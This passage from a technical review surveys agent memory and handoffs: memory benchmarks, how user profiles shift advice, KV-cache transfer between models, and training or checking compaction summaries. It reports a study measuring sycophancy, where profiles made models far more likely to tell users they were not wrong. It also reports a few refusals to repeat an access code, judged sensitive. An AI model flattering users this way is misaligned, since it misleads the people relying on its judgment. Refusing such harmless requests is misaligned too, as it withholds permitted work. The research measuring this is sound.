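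The perfect scores for stored records are due more to the test than to the format. Records don't change after they enter the database, and the questions named what to look up. When Zahn and Chana worded questions in unusual ways, the score fell to 80%. Ordinary retrieval, which searches for passages with a similar meaning, also scored 100% on up to 10,000 of the drug facts. In a set of near-duplicates, however, it found the right document only 20% of the time. The comparison therefore shows the advantage of keeping the original wording, which several kinds of store can do.

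### What a list of facts cannot hold

The ban in the debugging session can be stored in this format as (`settings.yaml`, may be edited, no), with the engineer's message as provenance. The state of the investigation fits the format badly. Suppose the store records that the database has been ruled out as the cause, with the slow-query log as the source. The next morning's session gets this conclusion without the reasoning, which was that the log had no entries for the nights the export failed. It also can't tell whether the earlier session was nearly certain or had only set the database aside to try something easier first. If a new error message then points to the database, the new session can't judge how much evidence it would take to reopen the question.

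Extra fields for reasons and confidence would help, but they could contain only what the predecessor knew to write down. The predecessor never learned that the log omits shorter queries, so no field would include that fact. A transcript at least includes the command that read the log, which might lead a careful successor to notice that the log has a threshold.

Many stores also keep successes and discard failures. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory, identifies one program-repair system as among the few that save a failed check as a separate record. Discarding failures is a serious problem for debugging. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) examined runs in which a separate memory agent reminded a working agent of earlier events. In its debugging tasks, the useful reminders covered what the agent had tried and observed, what had failed, and what still limited the solution.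 They worked when they arrived just as the agent was about to ignore one of these facts.

That timing is a problem for any store that returns memories only when queried. *DolphinBench* (2026) observes that the questions in question-and-answer tests prompt the agent to search its memory, whereas an agent at work has to "know to remember". For example, a test might ask whether the agent may edit `settings.yaml`. In a real session nobody asks, so the agent has to look up the rule unprompted before it opens the file.

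### Does memory improve later decisions?

Most benchmarks measure recall. *Harness the Memory* (2026) reports that no benchmark in its main suite makes later sessions depend on what the agent itself stored in earlier ones, so it uses MemoryArena to test this. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks*, built MemoryArena from 701 tasks, each a chain averaging about seven subtasks, with a separate session for each subtask. In one chain, the agent buys a television and must later choose a stand that fits it without being told the size again. Other chains involve adding travellers to a group trip, adding conditions to a web search, or proving the steps of a result from a mathematics or physics paper.

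The memory starts empty, and the agent adds to it after each session. GPT-5-mini did all the tasks in the table below, and only the form of the memory changed. "Retrieval" is the average for four systems that index and search the stored history. "Memory systems" is the average for five that extract, condense or reorganise what they store.

| What GPT-5-mini received | Shopping: subtasks passed | Travel: constraints met | Web search: tasks solved | Mathematics: tasks solved | Physics: tasks solved |
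|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 58% | 52% | 6% | 21% | 50% |
| Retrieval | 54% | 49% | 19% | 23% | 48% |
| Memory systems | 41% | 24% | 15% | 16% | 33% |

No agent completed any group trip. Stored memory clearly helped only in web search, where the record of one subtask can exceed 120,000 tokens and the full history becomes very long. He and colleagues also claim gains in mathematics and physics. Their figures support this for some retrieval systems, but all five memory systems scored below the full history in both subjects. There were only 20 physics tasks, so each one changes the score by 5 points.

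The more a system rewrote its memories, the worse the agent tended to do on tasks that needed an exact earlier result or time slot. He and colleagues suggest that the agent reasons better from its own consistent record than from rearranged fragments, and that it had not been trained to query these stores. The comparison did not include an agent without memory, so it ranks the methods but does not show how much any of them contributed.

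Results from coding are mostly discouraging too. *VibeMemBench* (2026), as cited in *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026), tested memory on 111 tasks from real projects, and 11 of 12 pairings of a model with a memory system did no better than the same model with memory off. The test left out Claude and GPT models because they were too expensive. *One Run Is Not Enough* itself studied a small coding agent that often repeated a command or reread a file, with 53 of 83 exact repeats coming after a compaction. It tried a simpler remedy, putting the last finding back into the context after each compaction, but this made no measurable difference to the number of tasks solved. In *REM* (2026), the same stored experience helped models of middling ability and lowered the strongest models' scores by several points, though each model had only one run per condition.

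Memory does work when the missing item is a fact that nobody could infer. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) set up a project with two interchangeable login modules, only one of which the team had approved, and nothing in the code showed which. In fresh sessions, both a strong model and a weak one chose the wrong module every time without memory, and never did with the decision on file. Each condition had only five trials, but the mechanism is plain. The ban on `settings.yaml` is also a fact that no amount of skill would reveal, whereas a capable successor could form the suspicion about the temporary file again from the logs.

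### How a profile changes the answer

Memory can also change what a model does when the task doesn't require memory. A user's profile adds tokens before the question, so two people who ask the same thing can get different advice.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested how a user's conversation history affects whether models suggest the user was wrong. Thirty-eight students used a chatbot for two weeks, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas ending in a question like "Was I wrong?", adapted from an online forum whose members had judged the writer to be at fault. Each model answered with no history, with a student's actual conversations, or with a profile that a model had distilled from those conversations. GPT-4o judged whether each answer avoided any suggestion that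 the user had done wrong, and its judgments matched the majority of human raters in 81.5% of the cases checked.

| Model | Agreed with no history | Change with conversations | Change with profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

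For the first three models, a short profile changed the answers far more than the long record it came from. Jain and colleagues think the instruction to personalise the reply, which came with the profile, may matter more than the facts about the user. Conversations generated by ChatGPT contained nothing about the student but also raised agreement by 5 to 15 points in three of the models. The study could not test the memory features of commercial products, which may build and load profiles differently.

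Xiang and colleagues tested factual questions instead. For example, a user might mention having been taught that the Great Wall is visible from space, and later ask neutrally whether it is. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 74% of such questions correctly with no memory, 62% with the full earlier dialogue, and between 56% and 63% with seven different memory systems. Here the full dialogue lowered accuracy about as much as the stored memories did, probably because each dialogue was designed to contain a misleading remark.

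Most of these errors came after the system had found the right memory, so better retrieval would not have prevented them. This was true of 61 to 62% of the errors by three memory systems, tested with the small model Qwen3-8B across the benchmark's five kinds of task. Many involved a preference that the user had since changed. With one of these systems, Mem0, the model was right 53% of the time when it received only the new version, but 26% when it also received the old one. The next morning's session could make the same mistake if the store kept both the early and the later note about the database.

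Telling the model to use memory only where appropriate improved DeepSeek's answers by 32 points when the full dialogue conflicted with the evidence, but it made personalised answers 13 to 21 points worse because the model ignored memories it should have used. Asking "Are you sure?" lowered accuracy on average with the full dialogue and with each of the three memory systems tested. Changing how the memories were laid out did less harm. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) grouped the same stored entries by area of life instead of listing them together. This reduced the intrusion of memories from one area into answers about another by 8.8% on average across seven models.

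## Can a model's internal state be passed on instead of text?

The records described so far are all text, which the successor has to read before it can continue. The successor could instead receive the predecessor's KV cache, the keys and values that the predecessor computed as it read. This is simple when the successor is a fresh session of the same model. Software saves the cache and loads it later, and the model continues without rereading. *LatentPort* (Villani, 2026) saved and restored the state of two Qwen3.5 models on 16 texts each, and both then scored every possible next token exactly as they had without the interruption.

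A saved cache has an entry for every token in the predecessor's context, including its reasoning. If the debugging session resumed from such a cache, the model would still have its suspicion about the temporary file, which the engineer's copy of the conversation doesn't mention.

The drawback is size. For each token, Qwen3-8B stores a key and a value in each of 36 layers. Each layer has 8 heads (parallel sets of keys and values), and each key or value is a list of 128 numbers:

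$$2 \times 36 \times 8 \times 128 = 73{,}728.$$

At two bytes per number, that is 147,456 bytes per token, or 14.7 gigabytes for 100,000 tokens. The same text stored as four-byte token numbers takes 0.4 megabytes, almost 37,000 times less. By Kvedaras and Rasymas's figures, the newer Kimi-Linear-48B would need under 1 gigabyte for its cache.

### Why another model can't use the cache

Another model has different weights, often a different tokenizer, and usually a cache of a different shape. Llama-3.1-8B's cache has 32 layers of keys and values with 128 numbers per head, while Llama-3.2-1B's has 16 layers with 64 numbers per head.

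Researchers who try to get around this have two aims. One is to give the successor the state it would have computed by reading the text itself. This saves time, but the result is at best the same as if the successor had read the text. The other is to give it something it wouldn't get from reading, such as a stronger model's understanding of the question. Only the second could pass on an interpretation that the text doesn't contain.

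### Inserting a cache unchanged

Some models of different sizes happen to have caches of the same shape. Khare (2026), in *Think Before You Speak*, used two such pairs from the Qwen3 family and inserted one model's cache directly into the other, with no training. Khare also tried blending the two caches:

$$(K, V)_{\text{blend}} = \theta\,(K, V)_{\text{other}} + (1-\theta)\,(K, V)_{\text{own}}.$$

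The table shows accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions on which guessing scores about 25%. In the last column, the other model wrote a one-sentence hint instead.

| Cache from → answering model | Own cache | Other model's cache | Best blend | Text hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B → 4B | 87.0 | 83.5 | 91.7 | 90.2 |
| Qwen3-4B → 8B | 91.2 | 39.2 | 91.7 | 92.0 |
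| Qwen3-1.7B → 0.6B | 52.7 | 24.4 | 61.1 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B → 1.7B | 73.9 | 23.7 | 74.7 | 70.3 |

Complete replacement worked tolerably in only one of the four directions, and even there the successor did worse than when it read the question. On MMLU-Pro, a harder test, the same 4B model's score fell from 41.1 to 27.8.

Blending tests the second aim, and the 4B model gained up to 8.6 points on another benchmark from the 8B model's cache. But both models have to read the same question first, so blending saves no reading. The scores are also slightly inflated, because each uses the best of nine blends, chosen using the test questions. When the 4B model helped the 8B model, a sentence of text did better than the best blend on all four benchmarks.

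### Translating between model families

A learned translator converts each cache entry into the successor's format. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *KV Cache Translation Across Heterogeneous Large Language Models*, translated among Llama-3.2 3B, Gemma-3 4B and Qwen-3 4B, which differ in depth, width and cache layout. Instead of one translator for all tokens, they train several and let a gate choose a few for each token:

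$$\mathrm{Tr}(z) = \sum_{m} g_m(z)\,\mathrm{Tr}_m(z).$$

Here *z* is the cache input for one token; Tr₁, Tr₂ and so on are the translators; and *g* is the weight the gate gives each translator. Training also pushes the successor's internal activations towards those it would have had after reading the text, so this tests the first aim.

Across all pairings and three sets of closed questions, the successors answered an average of 57.6% correctly, which is 95% of what they scored by reading the text. The best earlier method reached 39.1%. Some of the agreement with the text-reading scores means little, because on one set, which is mostly four-way multiple choice, Gemma scored about what guessing would give both by itself (23.5%) and with Llama's translated cache (22.9%).

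On questions whose answers are phrases from the text, successors scored higher with the translated caches than when they read the text themselves, reaching 121% of their own F1, whereas a perfect copy would only have matched it. The improvement appeared even when Llama received its own cache through the translator (0.53 compared with 0.44), with no second model to supply knowledge. Training the translator had apparently changed how the successor answers, perhaps by making its answers shorter.

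### Models that also keep a running state

Many newer models have layers that store nothing per token. Each keeps a matrix of fixed size, the recurrent state, and updates it as every token arrives. In the Qwen3.5 models, the update is

$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - \alpha_t S_{t-1} k_t)\,k_t^{\top}.$$

The factor α makes older content fade. The bracket is the difference between the new value *v* and what the faded state already returns for the key *k*, and β sets how much of that difference to write in. The resulting state can't be split back into tokens, so a translator that works token by token can't convert it.

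Villani moved such a state from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to the 9-billion-parameter one. Both have 24 recurrent layers with states of the same shape, and 8 attention layers with an ordinary key-value cache. The method translates keys and values with linear maps, copies the recurrent state unchanged, and adds a small trained correction. The smaller model read 4,096 tokens of a web document, then the larger one predicted the next 64. The table shows the average loss over 64 documents. Loss is the mean of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability given to each token that actually followed.

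| What made the predictions | Loss |
|---|---|
| 9B model after reading the document | 1.913 |
| 9B model with the 4B model's state | 1.989 |
| 4B model, continuing by itself | 2.042 |
| 9B model with no earlier text | 2.842 |
| 9B model with the state from another document | 3.178 |

The transferred state recovered (2.842 − 1.989) / (2.842 − 1.913), or 92%, of the benefit of reading. A state from the wrong document was worse than no state at all (last row), so the benefit depends on the content. In a separate test on books, the translated keys and values alone recovered only about an eighth of the benefit, so most of it depended on the recurrent part. Copying that part unchanged worked better than the learned maps that Villani tried, which suggests that the two models arrange it in similar ways.

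Villani trained the correction to match the larger model's own predictions, so this is also a test of the first aim. The two models gave the highest probability to the same next token 86% of the time, below the 90% required by the standard Villani had set in advance for near-equal quality.

### The broadest test of translation

Kvedaras and Rasymas went furthest, translating states in both directions between the models in each of two larger pairs. In the first pair, Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.8-27B, the states have the same shape. A linear map converts each token's keys and values, and two fitted matrices correct a copy of each head's recurrent state, $\hat{S} = A S B$. In the second pair, Kimi-VL has no recurrent state, while Kimi-Linear has one in 20 of its 27 layers. The translator predicts the inputs those layers would have received for each token, and Kimi-Linear runs its own updates on the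 predictions.

Training has two stages. The first fits the maps by least squares, pairing the two models' caches for the same text. The second adjusts them on ordinary chat conversations to reduce the divergence

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_v p_v \ln \frac{p_v}{q_v},$$

where *p* is the successor's probability for each possible next token after reading the text, and *q* its probability with the translated cache. The divergence is 0 when the two sets of predictions are identical. This makes rereading the definition of success, and any other reading of the text that came across from the predecessor would count as error.

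In each cell below, the first figure is for a successor that reread the text, and the second is for one with the translated cache. The third column gives the share of six-digit access codes that the successor found in texts of up to 32,000 tokens. The last column gives another model's ratings of chat replies, from 1 to 10.

| Handoff | CoQA: reply contains the answer | ARC-Challenge | Code found | Chat rating |
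|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 → Qwen3.8 | 79% / 81% | 97% / 98% | 98% / 100% | 5.5 / 5.5 |
| Qwen3.8 → Qwen3.5 | 82% / 84% | 97% / 96% | 100% / 94% | 5.4 / 5.6 |
| Kimi-VL → Kimi-Linear | 80% / 81% | 90% / 85% | 100% / 99% | 6.0 / 5.2 |
| Kimi-Linear → Kimi-VL | 82% / 78% | 88% / 85% | 100% / 100% | 4.3 / 4.2 |

Translation between the two Qwen models worked almost as well as rereading the text, and the first stage alone was nearly enough. It was harder to build a recurrent state for Kimi-Linear from a cache that has none. With only the first stage, Kimi-Linear found no codes, and after the second stage its chat replies were still clearly worse than when it read the text.

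Using a translated cache can save a lot of time. With a 64,000-token text, Qwen3.8 began answering after 0.3 seconds, compared with 14.9 seconds when it reread everything. Both models were on one machine, though, and the transfer moved over 4 gigabytes, which would take more than 3 seconds over a network link of 10 gigabits per second. For Kimi-Linear, which reads quickly, the translated cache was only about four times as fast as rereading at 32,000 tokens.

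Kimi-Linear needed to receive, in effect, the text along with the translated state to recall codes exactly. With the first version of its translator, it got the whole code right in 9 of 100 cases, although about 60% of the digits were correct. The revised translator identifies each token from the first layer of Kimi-VL's cache, where an entry depends only on the token itself, and then looks up Kimi-Linear's own representation of that token. Sending the token numbers directly also works.

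Tokens can be recovered from a cache's other layers too. A simple linear map typically identified between half and four fifths of the tokens from a single layer's entries. A company that hides its models' reasoning therefore could not share their caches without exposing much of that reasoning.

A low divergence doesn't guarantee that the successor model retains the facts. In a smaller trial on a third pair of models, with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next as the successor, leaving out the recurrent state raised the divergence only from 0.063 to 0.078 but cut the share of codes found from 86% to 13%. Divergence can stay low because most tokens in a reply are easy to predict without the relevant fact.

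### Switching back and forth

When two models alternate, the software can translate each new stretch of conversation once, or translate the whole cache again at every switch. The second method retranslates old material, much as repeated compaction summarises a summary. On 50 CoQA dialogues in which the two Kimi models took turns, Kimi-VL's fifth reply contained the right answer 70% of the time when it reread the conversation, 68% when each stretch was translated once, and 26% with repeated translation. The Qwen pair's answers became longer but stayed about as accurate.

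A model's habits can also pass to another model along with its internal state. Qwen3.5 starts about a third of its CoQA answers with a space, and Qwen3.8 never does. When Qwen3.8 received the copied state, 28% of its answers started with a space. The fitted correction removed this habit. Qwen3.5 never refuses to repeat the access code when it reads the text itself, but with Qwen3.8's translated state it refused 6 times in 100 because it treated the code as sensitive, while Qwen3.8 itself refused twice.

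Treating a code as sensitive is a judgement about the text, so this is a hint that a predecessor's interpretation can be passed on with its state. But the successor refused more often than its predecessor, and Kvedaras and Rasymas saw only these two signs, on one pair of models. Neither sign was visible in the divergence and accuracy figures.

### Giving the successor more than the text

In *BridgeKV*, Behnam, Sanyal and colleagues (2026) pursue the second aim directly. A large model reads the prompt and a small one writes the reply, with the translator trained so that the small model predicts what the large one would have said. On six pairs of models and five datasets, this always beat a small model given a comparable amount of extra training, and at best it closed 80% of the gap to the large model. However, the large model also writes the first token of the reply. When the answer is "yes"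 or "no", that token may be the whole answer, so some of the gain may not come from the cache.

A different setup is closer to a handoff in which the successor lacks part of the record. In *Latent Cache Flow*, Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026) gave each of two copies of a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, half of the paragraphs needed to answer a question. One copy passed the other a compressed summary of its cache. The second copy scored 35.1 F1 with this summary, 32.7 with a written message and 24.6 with no message. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models*, extended this to pairings of Qwen, Gemma and Llama models. Their method averaged 52.4 over five sets of questions, versus 48.9 for written messages.

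Rossi and colleagues' method also scored higher than the same model did when it read all the paragraphs itself (30.0). This is suspicious because a summary of half the evidence can hardly contain more information than all of it. Part of the gain could come from practice at the task, since they had trained the connection on questions of the same kind, while the model that read everything had no such training.

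Shen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer*, designed four controls to separate practice from communication:

- The connection carries only the fixed parts of the prompt, without the question.
- It carries the predecessor's state for an unrelated question.
- The researchers train the same connection with the successor at both ends.
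- They train the successor further, with no connection.

They then subtract the best control's score from the score with the real connection, so a positive margin is evidence that the predecessor contributed something. In the table, the successor is Qwen3-1.7B and the predecessor is a larger Qwen3 model with 8 or 235 billion parameters. Cache-to-Cache is an earlier method that merges two caches. PLatour, Shen and colleagues' own method, adds the predecessor's activations to the successor's. Each cell gives the gain over the successor alone, then the margin over the best control, both in percentage points.

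| Task | Cache-to-Cache | PLatour |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, answer at once | +18.5 / +11.7 | +21.3 / +14.5 |
| General knowledge, answer at once | +29.7 / +22.1 | +28.9 / +21.4 |
| Chemistry, answer at once | +21.9 / −16.7 | +39.5 / −1.0 |
| Chemistry, with reasoning | −0.4 / −24.9 | +27.9 / +3.3 |
| School mathematics, with reasoning | −5.0 / −12.7 | +8.5 / +0.2 |
| Harder mathematics, with reasoning | −5.5 / −14.4 | +4.8 / −4.1 |

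The first two rows show that the successor did get something from the predecessor. The predecessor may have largely worked out the choice while reading the question, much as a model can settle on a topic before writing its first word, in which case the successor only has to report it. When the successor had to reason, nearly all of the benefit either disappeared or could be obtained by training the successor alone. The only exception is chemistry with reasoning, where the margin is small.

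Even the large margins don't show whether the state carried an interpretation or just knowledge, because these questions have one right answer and the larger model is more likely to know it. Testing for interpretation would require a text that two equally capable models could read differently. In the debugging session, for example, they could disagree about whether the clean log rules out the database. The experiment would then check whether a successor given the predecessor's state follows the predecessor's reading or its own. None of these studies did this.

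### How far the tests reach

Most of the successors have fewer than 10 billion parameters. The largest, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, has 125 billion, but Kvedaras and Rasymas trained its translator only once and in one direction. Khare's tests use single multiple-choice questions, and Villani's stop 64 tokens after the handoff. The successors in the Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8 tests found access codes in texts of 128,000 tokens, sixteen times the longest text used in training, but finding a code is much simpler than continuing a piece of work.

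None of the tests gave the successor a cache from an agent halfway through a long task, with tool results, edited files and a plan in progress. Such a cache would include the entries for the predecessor's reasoning, and a faithful translation should put the successor in about the same state as reading that reasoning as text would. If the operator can send the reasoning trace itself, the translated cache would therefore mainly save time.

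## How can a handoff be made and tested so that more survives?

Most handoffs will continue to use text, which people usually judge by whether the facts are still in it. Salle and colleagues note that most studies of compaction measure what a summary retains, not how well the agent then works. A more direct test measures behavioural distortion, the difference between a model's next actions given the original history and its next actions given the reconstructed context.

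Suppose the model in the debugging session has three possible next actions, and the summary has lost the ban on `settings.yaml`.

| Next action | With the original history | With the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Run the export with one worker, set on the command line | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Read the export code | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Change the number of workers in `settings.yaml` | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, which Kvedaras and Rasymas used to train their cache translators, turns the two columns into one number:

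$$\sum_a p_a \ln\frac{p_a}{q_a} = 0.80\ln\frac{0.80}{0.50} + 0.15\ln\frac{0.15}{0.05} + 0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.45} \approx 0.43 \text{ nats}.$$

Here *p* is the probability that the model chooses an action when given the original history, and *q* is the probability when given the summary. The formula multiplies the logarithm of their ratio by *p* and sums the results over all actions.

Swapping the columns changes the result to 0.70, because the weights now come from the model with the summary, which edits the banned file 45% of the time. The original order mainly penalises a summary for making the predecessor's usual actions rarer, while the swapped order mainly penalises it for making unusual actions common. Total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences, is the same in either order. Here it is 0.40, the share of probability that has moved from one action to another.

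This summary could still score 95% on a test of recall if the history contained 20 facts and the summary left out only the ban. Chen and colleagues object to such tests because the tests treat all facts as equally important, while a fact's importance depends on what the agent will do later. Omissions accounted for about 90% of the compaction failures they examined. An omission doesn't contradict anything in the history, so a check for false statements won't find it either.

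Recall and behaviour often improve together. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) tested a method that treats rules differently from other content. The method preserved more of a safety policy than an ordinary summary did, and agents that used its output also behaved better.

### How much do summaries change the next action?

Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, measured distortion on AppWorld, the benchmark built on simulated apps. An agent there can look up lost information again, so any change in its behaviour is not simply due to facts that have become unavailable. MiniMax-M3 was both the agent and the summariser. At each decision after a compaction, the researchers sampled 24 next actions with the full history and 24 with each of three shorter records, without carrying any of them out. They compared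 the main software call in each action by total variation, corrected for sampling noise:

- With an older summary followed by the recent events word for word, the distortion was 0.149.
- With a new summary that covered the recent events as well, it was 0.233.
- With the older summary and no record of the recent events, it was 0.289.

On this scale, the new summary kept 40% of the influence that the recent events would have had if the agent could still read them in full. That figure is (0.289 − 0.233) / (0.289 − 0.149).

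For 590 compactions, the researchers also restored the state of the apps and ran the agent for up to five actions, both with the context from before the compaction and with the summary. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Does an Agent's History Tell You When Compaction Will Hurt?*, reanalysed these runs. In 344 of the 590 cases, the summary led to more errors or repeated calls within three actions. In one of these cases, the agent was going through payment requests. In all five runs with the original context, it fetched the next page, found it empty and carried on without an error or a repeated call. In four of the five runs with the summary, it used variables that the summary described but that were not defined, got an error and fetched the first page again.

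Pakhomov and Nijkamp used what the agent had been doing, such as its recent errors and the number of steps so far, to try to predict which compactions would do harm. When their rules still allowed at least 80% of compactions, they avoided only two to seven percentage points more of the harmful ones than random blocking would have. The operator therefore has to improve the record itself or check it.

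### Training a model to act as if it had the full history

Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, use distortion to train a model. The same model plays both teacher and student. The student writes a summary and continues from it, and the teacher, which still has the full history, estimates how likely it would have been to write each of the student's words. For a summary *m*, the distortion is

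$$D(m) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_j \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid \tilde h, s_j)\,\big\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid h, s_j)\big)\Big].$$

In this formula, *h* is the full history and *h̃* is the reconstructed context (the task, the summary and the latest step). The text written since the compaction, up to token *j*, is *s*, and π gives the model's probabilities for the next token. The student comes first, so this is the version that gives 0.70 in the example. Training maximises

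$$J = \mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[D(m)],$$

where *R* is 1 if the agent solves the task and 0 if it fails, and λ sets how much distortion counts.

The objective gives the model two learning signals. One is a reward for the summary as a whole, which is higher when the actions that follow are closer to the teacher's. The researchers compare each summary with those from other attempts at the same task. The other signal applies to every token *a* of the later actions and equals

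$$\ln\frac{\pi(a \mid h, s)}{\pi(a \mid \tilde h, s)}.$$

If each action in the debugging example were a single token, the one-worker run would get +0.47, reading the code +1.10 and editing `settings.yaml` −2.20, so training on this second signal would make the edit less likely. Preserving the ban still depends on the first signal, because the second can't restore a ban that the summary has dropped. It can only teach the student habits that usually agree with the full history, such as leaving shared configuration files alone.

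Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, to answer the research questions in BrowseComp-Plus and make the software repairs in SWE-bench Verified, using 300 training problems for each. The table gives the percentage solved.

| Training | Context | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32,000 tokens, with summaries | 40.7 | 45.8 |
| Task success only | Same | 58.2 | 46.8 |
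| Task success and the summary signal | Same | 56.7 | 47.9 |
| Task success and the action signal | Same | 60.3 | 47.1 |
| RECAP (all three) | Same | 62.8 | 51.1 |
| Task success only | 128,000 tokens, no summaries | 63.8 | 55.5 |

Adding both signals raised the scores by 4.6 and 4.3 points over training on task success alone and reduced the number of tool calls the agent needed. On BrowseComp-Plus, the agent then scored within a point of a model trained and tested with four times the context and no summaries.

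The coding gain is less secure than it appears in the table because it depends on λ. The model solved 51.1% of problems at the chosen value, 0.03, but 46.3%, 46.5% and 49.8% at the three larger values, so two of the four settings did slightly worse than training without the signals. The researchers chose 0.03 on a separate set of 100 problems, where it beat the largest value by one point. On BrowseComp-Plus, every value improved the score, though the test has only 150 questions and RECAP's results there varied by several points between evaluation runs. The results also cover success and effort rather than distortion, so they don't show how closely the trained model behaves as it would with the full history.

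### Training on the final result

*CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) rewards summaries based only on whether the task succeeds. The paper first shows how much the choice of summariser matters. With GLM-4.7-Flash as the agent throughout, the success rate on 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks was 49.0%, 50.5% or 55.5%, depending on which of three models wrote the summaries.

In ordinary training, a run ends when the context window is full. CompactionRL continues it in three steps:

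1. When fewer than 10,240 tokens of room remain, the model writes a summary.
2. It goes on from that summary and the last two turns. A run can include up to three compactions, which divide it into segments.
3. When the run ends, the result counts for every segment, including the summaries, so the model learns to write them in the same way as it learns to act.

An early summary has less influence on the result than a late one. The researchers therefore multiply the credit for each token by (γλ)ᴺ, where *N* is the number of tokens the model wrote in later segments and γλ is slightly below 1. (This λ is unrelated to RECAP's.) Without the adjustment, GLM-4.5-Air's score fell from 66.4% to 63.0%.

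With summaries in use, training raised that model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 59.8% to 66.4%. Training on the same kind of runs without giving the summaries any credit raised it to 64.5%, so most of the gain came from practice in continuing from summaries. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, the score rose from 21.3% to 26.2% with the full training but only to 21.7% when the summaries got no credit, so nearly all of the gain depended on training the summaries.

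Claude Opus 5 also rated summaries from 79 coding tasks on a scale from 0 to 5. The table compares CompactionRL with a model trained similarly but without compaction.

| What the judge rated | Trained without compaction | CompactionRL |
|---|---|---|
| The task's requirements | 3.67 | 4.00 |
| Current state of the work | 3.28 | 3.53 |
| Failures, diagnoses and rejected approaches | 3.38 | 3.48 |
| Next steps | 3.14 | 3.43 |
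| Usefulness for continuing | 3.05 | 3.15 |
| Average | 3.30 | 3.52 |
| Tasks solved, where both models compacted | 28.57% | 38.10% |

The average improved by 0.22, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.42. The success rates match 6 and 8 successes out of 21, so the difference could be as small as two tasks. Ratings for failures and rejected approaches, which are a large part of what a predecessor understands about its work, rose by only 0.10. In one case, the model without compaction training wrote a summary that presented an old database failure as current, although a later test had passed, and the agent kept debugging a problem that no longer existed.

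The two methods use different criteria for a good summary. Suppose a summary of the debugging session leaves out the mistaken conclusion that the database is not at fault, so the successor checks the database again and finds the slow query. CompactionRL would reward that summary, while RECAP's distortion term would penalise it because the predecessor would have gone on to the one-worker run instead. RECAP's task reward would favour the summary, and λ sets the relative weight of the two terms.

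RECAP's signal is useful in practice because it is based on the actions that directly follow each summary, whereas a final result mixes the effects of many decisions. But at a second compaction, the teacher's input already contains the first summary. If that summary dropped the ban, the ban is missing from the teacher's input too, and the loss isn't measured as distortion.

Nobody has compared the two on the same model. RECAP's gains are relative to GRPO, a simpler way of training on task success that compares several attempts at the same task. Li, Hou and colleagues tested a version of GRPO on GLM-4.5-Air and got 61.8%, well below the 66.4% they got with their own method. Part of RECAP's advantage might therefore disappear against a stronger baseline.

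Operators who use a commercial model usually can't train it in either way, but they can change the instructions for writing summaries. Min, Wu and colleagues automated this. For each of 12 compactions, the model wrote three summaries, and the researchers scored them by the extra errors and repeated calls that followed. The model then saw the best and worst summary from each set and proposed new instructions. The success rate on 168 AppWorld tasks was 77.1% with the best new instructions, compared with 71.4% with the strongest existing prompt and 85.7% with the full history.

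### Checking a summary before the agent uses it

In Slipstream, a system by Chen and colleagues, the agent typically completes two to four more steps from the original history while a model writes each summary. A judge then checks the summary against those steps, giving one mark out of 10 for the plan and another for the facts the steps relied on. If the average is at least 7, the agent switches to the summary, followed by the new steps word for word.

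If the average is lower, the agent pauses. The system uses the judge's diagnosis and the evidence in the new steps to repair the summary, for instance by restoring a dropped constraint. If it can't repair the summary, it falls back on ordinary compaction. The judge rejected 1.0 to 3.5% of summaries in web searches and 5.4 to 8.5% in coding. The share of runs affected can be higher because a run may include several compactions. If the judge rejects 7% of summaries, a run with five compactions has a 30% chance of at least one rejection.

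In tests with Qwen3.5-9B and Seed-OSS-36B, Slipstream raised the success rate by 2.6 to 8.8 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 1.3 to 4.6 points on BrowseComp. Running the two processes in parallel without a judge saved time but left accuracy about the same, so the gain came from the judge's check. The judge didn't need to be strong, since the 9-billion-parameter agent still gained 4.8 to 9.8 points on the coding tasks with a judge of 2 or 3 billion parameters. However, these agents compacted at only 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, so they produced many more errors for the system to catch than an agent with a large window would.

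A summary that scores 10 for the plan and 4 for the facts passes, even though the judge's instructions describe a 4 as missing key information that could cause confusion. The judge is also given only the summary and the new steps. It would detect that the ban on `settings.yaml` was missing from the summary if the agent mentioned the ban while setting up the one-worker run, but not if the agent spent those steps reading code.

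The same check could work for a planned switch to another model, as long as the predecessor can still run for a few more steps.

### Removing text instead of summarising it

Semenov and Dorofeev (2026), in *Beyond Compaction*, avoid summarising the whole history. The agent labels its work as it goes, dividing it into episodes of exploration, such as reading files, and episodes of action, such as editing them. For each action, it names the exploration that the action relied on. When the context exceeds a limit, software removes material in a fixed order:

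- Finished actions go first, oldest first, because their effects remain in the files.
- Exploration goes next, but only after every action that relied on it has gone.
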